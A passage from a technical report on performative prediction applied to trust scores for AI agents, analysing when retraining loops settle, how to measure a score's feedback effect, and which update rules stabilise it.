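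The softened router has a fixed point at 0.7, which is also the agent's true quality on an even mix of tasks, but retraining moves nearby scores away from it. An agent that starts at 0.71 gets successive scores of 0.68, 0.74, 0.62, 0.86, 0.5 and 0.9, and then alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 as it did with the sharp cut-off. If the change were spread over a range of 0.5 instead, the slope would be −0.8 and the score would settle at 0.7.

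*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the borderline case, where ρ is exactly 1. Each refit returns the negative of the current model, so the model alternates between its starting value and the negative of that value and never gets closer to the fixed point at 0.

A positive slope above 1 causes a different problem. Suppose an operator gives distrusted agents little background information and strict graders, and trusted agents full information and friendly graders, with most of the change in treatment around the middle of the scale. Let the next score be

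s(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.8 s(t)⁴/(s(t)⁴ + 0.0625).

This curve is S-shaped and has three fixed points, near 0.10, 0.50 and 0.79. Its slope at 0.50 is 1.6, so a small gap between the score and 0.50 grows by 60% in a week. An agent that starts at 0.45 scores 0.42, 0.36, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.11 over the next five weeks, and ends near 0.10. If it starts at 0.55, it scores 0.58, 0.61, 0.65, 0.69 and 0.73, and ends near 0.79.

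An agent that starts at the common default score of 0.5 is in the worst position, because its first few grades will determine where its score settles. If the company grades 25 tasks a week, chance typically moves the weekly pass rate by 0.1, which is enough to send the score up or down.

The slope is only about 0.49 at a score of 0.79 and about 0.05 at 0.10. An auditor who measured the feedback only near the agent's present score would find a weak loop and might conclude that the score could not have settled anywhere else. The theorem does not support that conclusion, because its ε must hold for every pair of possible scores. The curve's steepest slope over the whole range, and so its ρ, is about 1.7.

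For one score with a continuous response, the sign of the response is enough to rule out some problems. If raising the score never raises the pass rate, there is exactly one fixed point, and the only possible problem is oscillation. If raising the score never lowers the pass rate, the score can't oscillate and moves in one direction until it settles, whatever the value of ρ, but there may be several fixed points where it could settle.

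The operator of a purely positive loop can therefore test it by running the retraining twice, starting once from a score of 0 and once from a score of 1. If both runs end at the same value, every other start must end there too, because its scores always lie between those of the two runs. With the S-shaped curve, the runs would end at 0.10 and 0.79, showing that the settled score depends on the starting score. The test also works for many scores at once, as long as raising one agent's score never lowers another agent's pass rate. That condition fails when agents compete for the same easy tasks.

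Scores that would each settle alone can also fail to settle when they affect each other. Suppose two marketplaces score the same agent, and the graders in each can see both scores. Near the fixed point, a rise of 0.1 in a marketplace's own score raises its pass rate by 0.05, and a rise of 0.1 in the other's score raises it by 0.06. If only one marketplace retrained, the feedback slope would be 0.5 and its score would settle. If both retrain when both scores are 0.1 above the fixed point, the new scores are 0.11 above it, so the error grows.

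*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) extends the convergence theorem to such systems. A matrix replaces the single loop strength, and its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, must be below 1. If it is, there is one stable combination of models, and retraining approaches it at a geometric rate from any starting point. In the two-marketplace example, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the condition fails, but neither marketplace could discover this from its own feedback slope.

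### A condition that is often too strict

Retraining is guaranteed to settle if ρ is below 1, but it can still settle when ρ is higher. In the S-shaped example, ρ is 1.7 and the score settles wherever it starts. The theorem's ρ can also be large simply because of how the designer wrote the loss.

Suppose the company with the lenient graders switches from squared loss to logarithmic loss, a common choice for pass-or-fail data, and keeps all scores between 0.05 and 0.95. The best score is still the pass rate, so retraining gives the same sequence of scores as before and settles at 0.857. But logarithmic loss is steep near the ends of the scale. Its β is 400 and its γ is about 1.1, so ρ is about 108. Even if we count only the smoothness in the data, which is all the proof uses, ρ is 5.7. For a single score, the feedback slope of 0.3 is a much better guide to whether retraining will settle.

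Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation shows a similar gap in a larger model. They trained a logistic regression to predict default from ten features, using records of 18,357 loan applicants from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could manipulate three of the features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. After each refit, every applicant shifted these three features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. The shifts did not change who defaulted, so applicants were only gaming the score.

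A penalty on large weights, with γ = 1000/n, made the loss strongly convex. Here n is the number of applicants, so γ was about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem could cover only values of ε below about 0.027.

The simulation used ε values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged in a few rounds for the small values and diverged when ε was too large. Only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition; at ε = 1, ρ was already above 36. In a smaller version with two features, both open to manipulation, the model swung back and forth when ε was large, much like the router with a steep negative slope.

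One likely reason for the gap is that γ includes only the curvature that the penalty guarantees, while the logistic loss adds more wherever predictions are uncertain. The simulation is also easier to settle than a real system, because every applicant followed the same smooth rule and each refit used the whole population. The simulation shows that the condition can be far too strict, but it doesn't establish a higher threshold that an operator could safely use instead.

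The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in the model's parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, by Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, places conditions on the model's predictions instead. Khorsandi and colleagues sharpened this result. Their version measures sensitivity, ε, by the χ² divergence, which compares probabilities in relative terms, so a change of 0.01 matters more for a rare outcome than for a common one. Retraining converges if √ε × M/γ is below 1, where M is the maximum slope of the loss and γ is its strong convexity in the predictions. They also proved that this convergence rate is the best possible under these assumptions.

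The newer condition can be harder to meet than the original. For the lenient graders with squared loss, M and γ are both 2. The χ² sensitivity is largest when the score is 1 and only 10% of the work fails, where it equals 0.3²/(0.9 × 0.1) = 1. The newer formula then gives 1, which doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle, while the original theorem gives 0.3, which does. Meeting either condition is enough, so an operator can try both.

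The ICLR blog post *Performative Prediction made practical* says the theory is hard to apply partly because of these strict assumptions, and uses visualizations to study convergence when they do not hold. For trust scores, plotting the next score against the current one over the whole range would show most of what an operator needs. However, drawing that curve requires data from scores the system would not normally use.

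### Finding a fixed point when ρ is above 1

If retraining fails to settle, another method might still find a stable model. But Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, in general, finding one becomes very hard (PPAD-complete) as soon as ρ is slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Solving one is like looking for the end of a path in a vast network of one-way paths, where every junction has at most one way in and one way out. You are shown where the path starts, so you know that it must end somewhere. You can follow it, but it may pass through more junctions than any computer could visit, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Another PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating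 alone.

The problem is hard even with squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model, as the lenient graders' pass rate does. The more accurate the answer has to be, the closer ρ can be to 1 in hard cases. With a tolerance of 0.001, some hard cases have ρ no greater than about 1.07.

When ρ is 1 or below, by contrast, an efficient method exists, even when plain retraining cycles forever. Its running time grows only moderately with the number of parameters and decimal places. Efficient methods also exist for values very slightly above 1, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt.

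A second result applies when an operator can learn about the system only by putting a model into use and seeing what the refit returns. Each such trial takes a week for a company that refits on Sundays. In the worst case, when ρ is slightly above 1, the number of trials needed to find a fixed point grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

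These difficulties may not apply to a small system. With one score and a continuous response, the operator can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, whatever the value of ρ. The operator first holds the score at 0.5 for a while and measures the pass rate. If the pass rate is higher than 0.5, there is a fixed point above 0.5, and if it is lower, there is one below. Ten such steps locate the fixed point to within 0.001, apart from noise in the grades. If the company has twenty agents and each one's pass rate depends only on its own score, it can run all twenty searches at the same time.

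Finding a stable model gets harder as more scores affect one another. With two parameters, the hardness proof by Anagnostides and colleagues covers only answers far more precise than the two decimal places a trust score needs. With twenty interacting scores, trying every combination of ten values for each would take 10²⁰ trials. However, mathematicians constructed the hard cases for the proof, and a real system may have structure that makes the search easier, such as feedback that is positive throughout. The result also applies to finding a single stable model, so an operator who accepts a random mixture of models can avoid the difficulty.

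A search can find a fixed point where retraining won't stay. On the S-shaped curve, the halving method first tries 0.5 and gets a pass rate of 0.5, so the search ends at once. This is the unstable fixed point, so if the company then went back to weekly refits, chance variation in the grades would soon send the score toward 0.10 or 0.79.

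## Measure how strongly the score moves the data

With one score, the feedback slope largely determines whether weekly refits will settle, so the operator needs to estimate it in the running system. The obvious method is to check whether agents with higher scores get better grades, but this doesn't work. Suppose no grader ever sees a score and every agent gets the same mix of tasks, so the feedback slope is 0. If the scores are accurate, agents with a score of 0.9 pass 90% of their tasks and agents with 0.6 pass 60%. A line through these points has a slope of 1, simply because good agents have earned good scores. (This calculation and the others below that name no source are elementary ones made for this report.)

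*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that the problem is general. If a fixed rule computes each prediction from known facts about a person, you usually can't use the logs to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of those facts. Randomness in the predictions solves this, provided the system records which prediction was in use for each outcome.

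The error can be large. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes an online marketplace that randomly swapped the positions of professionals in its search results. Higher positions attracted more customers, but the effect was much smaller than the company had estimated from earlier, non-randomized data. The harm from randomizing was tolerable.

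*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) uses the change in prediction error as a stand-in for the change in the data. When grades are pass or fail, this can miss the change entirely. A trust score of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on either grade, so the average error stays at 0.25 even if the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Shift the score at random

The most direct test is to change the score at random. For each task, the system adds or subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score with equal probability, then passes the altered score to the router, the graders and everything else that uses it. The system records the shift alongside the grade. Any systematic difference between the two groups of tasks is an effect of the score, and the slope is the difference in their pass rates divided by 0.2.

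If the true slope is 0.3, the pass rates will differ by 0.06. For pass rates near 0.7, the usual formula gives the number of tasks needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.06² ≈ 915.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. One agent with 100 graded tasks a week would need more than four months to supply both groups. Twenty such agents could supply them in a week, but the result would be an average over all twenty agents. Detecting a shift half as large, 0.05, would require four times as many tasks.

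A test of this size can detect the loop but can't measure it precisely. The 95% margin of error on the slope is about 0.21, so an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with anything from 0.09 to 0.51. That is precise enough to show that the slope is well below 1. Cutting the margin to 0.05 would take about 16,000 tasks in each group.

If the operator only wants to measure how the score affects the graders, LLM judges can grade each piece of work twice in separate sessions, once with each shifted score. Differences in quality between pieces then cancel out. If the judges are otherwise perfectly consistent, about 130 pieces are enough to detect the same 0.06 difference.

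The random-shift test assumes that a shift on one task doesn't affect the results of other tasks. Graders who see the same agent at 0.8 in the morning and 0.6 in the afternoon may stop believing the number, which would make the estimated slope too small. Keeping the shift constant for each pair of grader and agent avoids this, but the test then needs more tasks, because the grades within a pair are no longer independent. The router causes another problem, because sending work to one agent takes it away from another.

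### A field experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, relied on the same assumption when they measured how much a search engine's ranking affects clicks. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before the page appeared. The extension chose an arrangement at random for each new search, such as the original order or one with the first two results swapped, and reused it if the search was repeated. They also discarded each participant's first four days of clicks, in case people behaved differently just after joining.

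Over five months, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, nearly all on Google. The top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one position. Moving it down two positions lowered its share by 27 percentage points. The researchers recruited the participants personally or by email, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. However, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the UK.

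Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that retrained its ranking on those clicks would therefore tend to confirm the order it already had. The same could happen in a marketplace that lists agents by trust score and counts each client's choice as evidence of quality.

### Compare agents on either side of a cut-off

If a system has a cut-off, the operator can estimate its effect without randomizing anything. Suppose agents with a score of 0.7 or more get less supervision. An agent at 0.699 and one at 0.701 are probably about equally good, but the system treats them differently. The operator fits one line to the results of agents just below the cut-off and another to the results of those just above it. The gap between the two lines at 0.7 estimates the effect of less supervision. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

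*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design to evaluate a system that predicts each student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system adds a margin of error, about 0.03 for most students, to the predicted chance, and labels a student high-risk if the total is below 0.785. The state recommends that schools help those students first. If that help works, more of them will graduate on time than the system predicted.

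Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. At the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, and its confidence interval also included zero.

The researchers checked for common faults in such comparisons. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, as they might if someone had manipulated them, and students on both sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. The estimate was 5.7 points with half the range around the cut-off and 2.4 with double the range, and neither was distinguishable from zero. In a separate test, adding the system's predictions to a model that already had the students' other data did not improve its forecasts of who would graduate.

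Trust scores are more open to bunching, because an agent's maker can watch the score and work to raise it until it just clears the cut-off. Small samples are also a problem. The Wisconsin study started with records of about 215,000 students and still had a margin of error of nearly 7 points, while a company with twenty agents may have none near its cut-off. The method is better suited to large marketplaces, or to long records of agents whose scores have crossed the cut-off many times.

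The operator can also compare the pass rates on each side of the cut-off with the cut-off itself to check for two problems described earlier. Scores may cycle, as with the router that gave hard tasks to trusted agents, or they could settle on either side of the cut-off, as with the graders who were lenient only toward agents in good standing.

### Are the effects weak and smooth?

The convergence theorem assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model, and its condition ρ < 1 requires that response to be weak. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* calls these restrictions "patently false in practice" and cites the Wisconsin and search studies. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) write that the Wisconsin study demonstrates a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off. The study claims less than that,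 because its interval includes zero. Even if schools treat students differently on either side of the cut-off, graduation rates need not jump there.

The search experiment is better evidence that effects can be strong. In any ranking, even a tiny difference in score can move a result by a whole position, and the top result lost 44% of its clicks when it moved down one position. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a smaller effect from an observational study of search advertising, where the top slot drew about 21% more clicks than the second. Neither result gives a slope for trust scores, because both compare positions rather than scores. But they do show that an operator whose system ranks agents can't safely assume the loop is weak.

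Some smoothness can survive a cut-off when all agents share it and the cut-off itself is what moves. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, give the example of a bank that lends to applicants above a threshold. A small move of the threshold changes the decision only for the few applicants between its old and new positions. If a loan changes the chance of repayment by λ, and the density of applicants' scores is never more than B, the sensitivity is at most λB. (They measure it by total variation distance, which for pass-or-fail grades is again the difference in pass rates.)

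If trust scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, their density is 2, so a jump of 0.3 in the pass rate gives a sensitivity bound of 0.6. If all the scores lie evenly between 0.68 and 0.72, the density is 25 and the bound rises to 7.5. In either case, an agent whose score moves from 0.699 to 0.701 still gets the full 0.3 jump in its pass rate.

### Divide each change by the one before

An operator who has been retraining for a few weeks can roughly estimate the feedback slope from past scores. As a score approaches its fixed point, each change is the feedback slope times the previous change. For example, successive changes of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.009 give a slope of 0.3, because 0.03/0.10 and 0.009/0.03 both equal 0.3.

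This ratio test takes no extra work and includes feedback through other scores. In the earlier example of two marketplaces that score the same agent, the ratio would approach 1.1 if both kept retraining, which correctly shows that the scores don't settle. Randomly shifting one marketplace's score would give a slope of only 0.5.

However, the test assumes that only feedback moves the score. If an agent improves by 0.01 every week, its score will eventually rise by 0.01 every week, and the ratio will be 1 with or without a feedback loop. A scoring rule that includes old results also raises the ratio. If each new score is 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest pass rate, the ratio is 0.9 with no feedback and 0.93 with a slope of 0.3.

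Chance is often a bigger problem. With 100 graded tasks a week, it would typically move the first ratio, 0.03/0.10, up or down by about 0.5. Once the score has settled, it changes only by chance, and a rise tends to be followed by a fall because a lucky week tends to be followed by a less lucky one. If the operator then fits a line to successive changes, its slope will be about −(1 − a)/2, which is −0.35 when the true slope a is 0.3.

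The operator can get a clearer result by moving the score far from its fixed point and watching it return. Even then, with 100 tasks a week and a score that starts 0.4 below the lenient graders' fixed point, the first ratio would typically be wrong by about 0.2.

### Slopes elsewhere on the scale, and slower responses

A measured slope applies only near the scores tested, so a random-shift test near the top of the S-shaped curve would miss its steep middle. Discontinuity tests have the same limit. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) found that students who narrowly failed their first course were less likely to drop out than those who narrowly passed, but stresses that this applies only to students at the margin.

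Testing the rest of the scale means using scores that the system would not normally assign. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that collecting data this way can be very expensive or even unethical. Giving an unreliable agent a test score of 0.9 is reasonable when it handles practice tasks, but not when it handles real payments.

A cut-off that the operator doesn't know about can also distort the estimate. If the pass rate jumps by 0.3 at a score of 0.7, shifting an agent's score from 0.7 by 0.1 in each direction gives a slope of 1.5, and shifting it by 0.05 gives 3. A smooth response would give about the same slope both times, so repeating the test with a smaller shift can help reveal a cut-off.

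The tests can miss slow responses too. A grader reacts to a score immediately, but an agent's maker may need months to learn what raises the score and change the agent. Shifting the score separately for each task can't detect this, because every agent gets both shifts equally often. To detect it, the operator would have to keep some agents' scores shifted up and others' shifted down for months. If the data depend on the whole history of models, a case Farina and Perdomo also cover, no single slope describes the loop.

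### Separate better work from better grades

A higher score may get an agent fuller instructions, so that it does better work, or a more lenient grader, so that only its record improves. Either can produce a slope in recorded grades, so the slope alone doesn't show whether the work changed. To separate the two, the operator can have independent auditors check a random sample of tasks from both groups in the random-shift test, without seeing the scores or the shifts. The table gives an invented example.

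| | Score raised by 0.1 | Score lowered by 0.1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pass rate | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Audited pass rate | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Distortion (recorded minus audited) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Here, 0.1 of the 0.3 slope comes from better work and 0.2 from distortion. The whole slope affects whether the score settles, but only the distortion makes the record overstate the quality of the work.

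If the graders' only mistake is to pass bad work, about 800 audits in each group are enough to detect the difference in distortion, because the auditors and graders judge the same tasks. Detecting the real difference of 0.02 in work quality would take more than 9,000.

If the router uses the score to choose tasks, the audit results need the same correction for task mix as the grades. Otherwise, an agent that gets harder tasks when its score rises will seem to have become worse.

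## Choose how the score is updated

An operator who has estimated the feedback slope can choose an update rule that suits it. Plain retraining replaces the score each week with the latest pass rate. The operator could instead move the score only part of the way to that rate, pull it toward a default value, or refit it on every grade since the system began. These rules all change how the score moves, and some also change the value it settles at. As before, calculations without a cited source are elementary ones made for this report.

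### Moving averages

If f(s) is the pass rate when the score is s, a moving average with step η gives

s(t+1) = (1 − η) s(t) + η f(s(t)).

Near a fixed point, the slope of this rule is 1 − η + ηa, where a is the slope under plain retraining. The fixed points do not change, because a score that stops changing must satisfy s = f(s) whatever the step size. An agent with lenient graders and a true quality of 0.6 still ends up at 0.857.

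A small enough step η keeps oscillations from growing. If a = −1.4, plain retraining overshoots by more each week, but the moving average has a slope of 1 − 2.4η, which stays above −1 for any η below 0.83. The best step is 1/(1 − a), or about 0.42 in this case, because it makes the slope zero and takes a nearby score almost straight to the fixed point.

A moving average can't stabilize the score where the slope is steep and positive. If a = 1.6, as in the middle of the S-shaped curve, the moving average has a slope of 1 + 0.6η, which is above 1 for every η. With η = 0.1, a gap between the score and 0.50 grows by 6% a week, compared with 60% without averaging. The score still drifts toward 0.10 or 0.79, but so slowly that the operator may think it has settled.

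With a sharp cut-off there is no fixed point, but a small step keeps the score close to the cut-off. Under the router that gives hard tasks to agents scoring 0.7 or above, plain retraining makes the score alternate between 0.5 and 0.9. With a step of η = 0.1, the score eventually stays between 0.68 and 0.72.

Small steps make the score settle more slowly but with less chance variation. With the lenient graders and η = 0.1, a score that starts 0.857 from its fixed point takes 62 weeks to get within 0.01 of it, compared with four weeks under plain retraining. Assuming 100 graded tasks a week, the chance variation in the settled score falls from about 0.037 to 0.01.

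### Moving averages in current proposals

*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes an agent's reputation as a moving average of its task scores, which combine quality and punctuality. They write that reputation converges toward the agent's average performance. But that average can depend on reputation. In their simulation, agents with better reputations are more likely to get tasks, and busier agents are more likely to fail, so a better reputation can lead to lower scores.

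Qi and colleagues started all 20 agents at a reputation of 0.5. After 50 rounds the mean was 0.488, with every agent between 0.429 and 0.558, although mean task quality over the run was 0.82. They suggest that the scores had reached a moderate equilibrium. But a moving average that starts at 0.5 and takes in results near 0.82 should rise, whatever its step size, so the stable scores are poor evidence that the rule measured the agents' quality.

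Before averaging in each new result, *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) subtracts one penalty for the agent's failure rate over its whole history and another for recent anomalies. This moves the fixed point. Suppose only success counts and each penalty has a weight of 0.2. The score of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time then settles at 0.8 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.72. The penalties also strengthen the loop, because each extra success raises the result and lowers both penalties. A feedback slope of 0.8 would become 1.12, turning a loop that settles into one that runs away.

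DART's task assignment works against this. It picks agents at random, with odds based on the exponential of a suitability score. If skill, reputation and workload have equal weight in that score, an agent with reputation 1 is at most 1.4 times as likely to get a task as an equally skilled and busy agent with reputation 0. In five simulated runs of 150 rounds, adding reputation to skill-based assignment raised the success rate from 89.1% to 90.4%, a smaller change than the typical spread between runs.

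Many systems update scores after each task instead of each week, so the weekly step depends on how much work an agent gets. If each task has a step of 0.05, an agent with 20 tasks a week has a weekly step of 0.64, while one with two tasks has a weekly step of about 0.10. In a baseline that Zhang and colleagues tested, agents without new feedback keep their old scores. A distrusted agent that gets little work is therefore slow to recover.

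The old score can also influence the new result directly. In one condition of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, a language model reads a record of the latest negotiation, rates each partner, and applies a moving average. The rating prompt includes the current trust scores. If each rise of 0.1 in the old score raised the new rating by 0.03, a step of 0.2 would give a slope of 0.86 instead of the intended 0.8. The operator can avoid this by hiding the old score from the model and doing the averaging in ordinary code.

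### Shrinking toward a default

Shrinkage adds a penalty r(s − m)² to the squared loss, where m is a default score and r is the weight on it. Retraining then gives

s(t+1) = (f(s(t)) + r m)/(1 + r),

and the feedback slope falls from a to a/(1 + r). Unlike a moving average, shrinkage can therefore tame a steep positive slope. The steepest part of the S-shaped curve has a slope of about 1.7, so r = 0.8 brings the slope below 1 everywhere and leaves a single fixed point. With m = 0.5, that fixed point is 0.5. Every agent on this curve ends up with the default score, so the score is stable but carries no information.

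Weaker loops have the same drawback, but it is milder. With the lenient graders, r = 1 and m = 0.5, the agent with q = 0.6 settles at 0.647 instead of 0.857, and the new score happens to be much closer to the truth. An agent with q = 0.3 settles at 0.471 instead of 0.429, so its score moves further from the truth. The gap between the two agents' scores shrinks to 0.18, although the true gap is 0.3.

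Common formulas already contain some shrinkage. A Beta score computed from n tasks has r = 2/n and m = 0.5, so with 100 tasks r is 0.02 and barely affects the loop. The cautious score in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* shrinks the success rate toward 0.5 with r = 3.84/n, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. This score also decays toward 0.5, but that does little to weaken an active loop, because the score hardly decays when an agent gets new results every day.

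### Refitting on the whole history

Under squared loss, refitting on all grades so far sets the score to their overall average. If every week has the same number of grades, the refit in week t moves the score 1/t of the way toward that week's average. These steps eventually become small enough to stop any oscillation, even when the feedback slope is −1.4 or −10.

Positive loops settle very slowly under this rule. The distance from the fixed point shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1 − a). With a slope of 0.3, cutting the remaining distance to a tenth takes about 27 times as many weeks as have already passed. With a slope of 0.9, it takes 10 billion times as many, while plain weekly refits take 22 weeks. Pooling also makes the score slow to reflect a real change in the agent, because after two years of weekly data, a new week carries less than 1% of the weight.

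The threshold example, in which an agent fails every task at a score of 1/2 or more and passes every task below it, has no fixed point. There, refitting on the whole history from a starting score of 1 no longer alternates between 1 and 0 but gives

1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, ...

The score approaches 1/2 and is 0.495 by week 100, but the agent's work does not settle. The agent still fails everything one week and passes everything the next, because the score keeps crossing the cut-off.

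### Regret and stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo proved that this behaviour is one case of a general result. It uses a measure called regret, the extra loss from the models that were actually in use compared with the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(z(t); θ(t)) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z(t); θ).

Both sums run over rounds 1 to T, and z(t) is the data from round t. A method is no-regret if its regret per round, Regret(T)/T, shrinks toward zero no matter what data arrive.

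The result concerns a mixture of models, which means that the system picks a model at random each time it needs a score. A mixture μ is stable to within δ if no single model would beat it by more than δ on the data that the mixture produces:

E[ℓ(Z; θ)] ≤ min over θ′ of E[ℓ(Z; θ′)] + δ,

where the system draws θ from μ, and Z then follows D(θ). Farina and Perdomo's theorem is that if a deterministic no-regret method runs for T rounds with a bounded loss, the mixture that gives equal weight to each of its T models is stable, on average over the random data, to within Regret(T)/T. The theorem holds for every distribution map, including those with jumps.

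The proof compares the mixture with any fixed model θ\*. The mixture's average disadvantage against θ\* is the sum of two parts. The first is the disadvantage on the data that arrived, which is at most Regret(T)/T by definition. The second is the difference between each round's expected disadvantage and the one that occurred.

The second part averages out. The method fixes θ(t) from earlier data, and z(t) is then a fresh draw from D(θ(t)), so the error in round t has an expected value of zero given everything that came before. The running total of these errors, called a martingale, also has an expected value of zero. The proof does not use how D(θ) changes with θ. The first part can handle feedback because no-regret methods keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data.

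Refitting on the whole history is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. For one trust score between 0 and 1 and squared loss, Farina and Perdomo's bound is (ln T + 1)/T. After 52 weekly refits the bound is 0.095, which is weak because a score with a gap that large could differ from its pass rate by 0.31. If the company instead updates after each of 5,200 tasks, the bound is 0.0018, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.04.

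Refitting on the whole history may fail if the loss is not strongly convex. With absolute error, for example, the fit can keep jumping between 0 and 1. Gradient descent instead moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the latest loss. It works for any convex loss with bounded gradients, although its guarantee improves only as 1/√T.

### What agents face under a mixture

To deploy the mixture, the company keeps its past scoring models and draws one at random for each task. The router and graders use that model's score. In the threshold example, about half the draws give a score of exactly 1/2 and the agent gets a task it fails, while the rest give a score slightly below 1/2 and it gets a task it passes. Two equally good agents can be treated differently on the same day because of the random draw.

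The company can't replace the draw with the average of the scores. In this example the average is just below 1/2, so the agent would pass every task and the next refit would return a score of 1. The same problem arises if the company draws a model for each task but shows graders only the average, because the graders would then respond to the average, which the theorem does not cover.

A mixture avoids the hardness result for single stable models, but its stability is a weaker property. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (a September 2026 follow-up by the same researchers) contains an example in which the outcome is always two-thirds of the score. The only stable single score is 0. But a mixture that uses a score of 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise is also exactly stable, even though its scores average 0.75 and the outcomes average 0.5.

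A mixture does not remove the dependence on the starting score either. On the S-shaped curve, always using 0.10 is a stable mixture of one model, and so is always using 0.79. A stable mixture, like a stable score, may still be wrong about true quality.

### Stability in fewer deployments

The follow-up reduces the number of models an operator has to try. The operator deploys a model, collects a batch of data, and calculates which way the parameters should move to lower the loss on that batch. They then rule out the part of the parameter space in the opposite direction and deploy a model near the middle of what is left. They repeat this until the remaining region is small enough. An offline calculation then weights the models already tried so that the parameter changes calculated from their data roughly cancel.

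With one score, this amounts to the halving search described earlier, followed by a mixture. In the threshold example, the operator would deploy seven scores: 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on up to 0.492. The agent fails everything at 0.5, which pulls the score down, and passes everything at 0.492, which pulls it up. Using each of these two scores about half the time gives a mixture that is stable to within 0.004. The general bound for refitting on the whole history guarantees that accuracy only after about 2,200 rounds.

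For d parameters and an accuracy of δ, the method needs d log(1/δ) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Under earlier guarantees, that number grew as a power of 1/δ. The follow-up also proves that when δ is below about 1/d, every method, even a randomized one, needs nearly as many deployments in the worst case. Each deployment needs roughly 1/δ samples for a strongly convex loss and 1/δ² for other convex losses.

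For d = 20 scores that affect one another and an accuracy of δ = 0.01, d log(1/δ) is about 92, before counting constant factors. At one deployment a week, 92 deployments take nearly two years, and the agents may well change in that time.

If ρ is at most 1, the operator can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters of the models in it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* proves that this single model is stable to the same accuracy. Averaging works here because the method's mixtures meet a stronger condition than ordinary stability. It would fail for the mixture of 0 and 1 above, where the average score of 0.75 produces an outcome of 0.5. The number of deployments the method needs does not grow as ρ approaches 1, so it can help where plain retraining would take years. It also works at ρ = 1, where retraining may cycle forever.

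These guarantees require a convex loss. The follow-up gives a nonconvex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4, so the guarantees do not generally extend to scoring models built from neural networks.

### How often to deploy a new score

Updating a score and putting it into use are separate decisions. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for gradient descent. Greedy deployment puts the new model into use after every sample. Lazy deployment keeps the old model in use through many updates, then deploys the result.

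When ρ is below 1, both greedy and lazy deployment reach the stable model. Greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ samples, and as many deployments, to reduce the expected squared distance from the stable model to δ. Lazy deployment can use far fewer deployments if it collects more data before each one. For a distance of about 0.01, which makes δ 0.0001, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 deployments and 10,000 samples, ignoring constants, while one lazy schedule needs about 100 deployments but a million samples.

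In a simulation where the average outcome rose with the prediction, greedy deployment did better when the feedback was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Similarly, in the credit-scoring simulation, greedy deployment was preferable at ε = 0.001, while lazy deployment was much better at ε = 100, a value far beyond the range the theorems cover.

For a single score, greedy deployment with a step of 1/t is the same as pooling the history, which is extremely slow when the feedback slope is 0.9. Lazy deployment with large batches is close to plain retraining, which is much faster. An operator who knows the slope a can speed up greedy deployment by multiplying its steps by 1/(1 − a), because the distance then shrinks as 1/t. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a similar correction in their step sizes.

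The advice to deploy lazily in strong loops does not apply when the slope is steep and negative. At a = −1.4, for example, lazy deployment with large batches oscillates as plain retraining does, while greedy deployment with small steps settles.

### When the data depend on past scores

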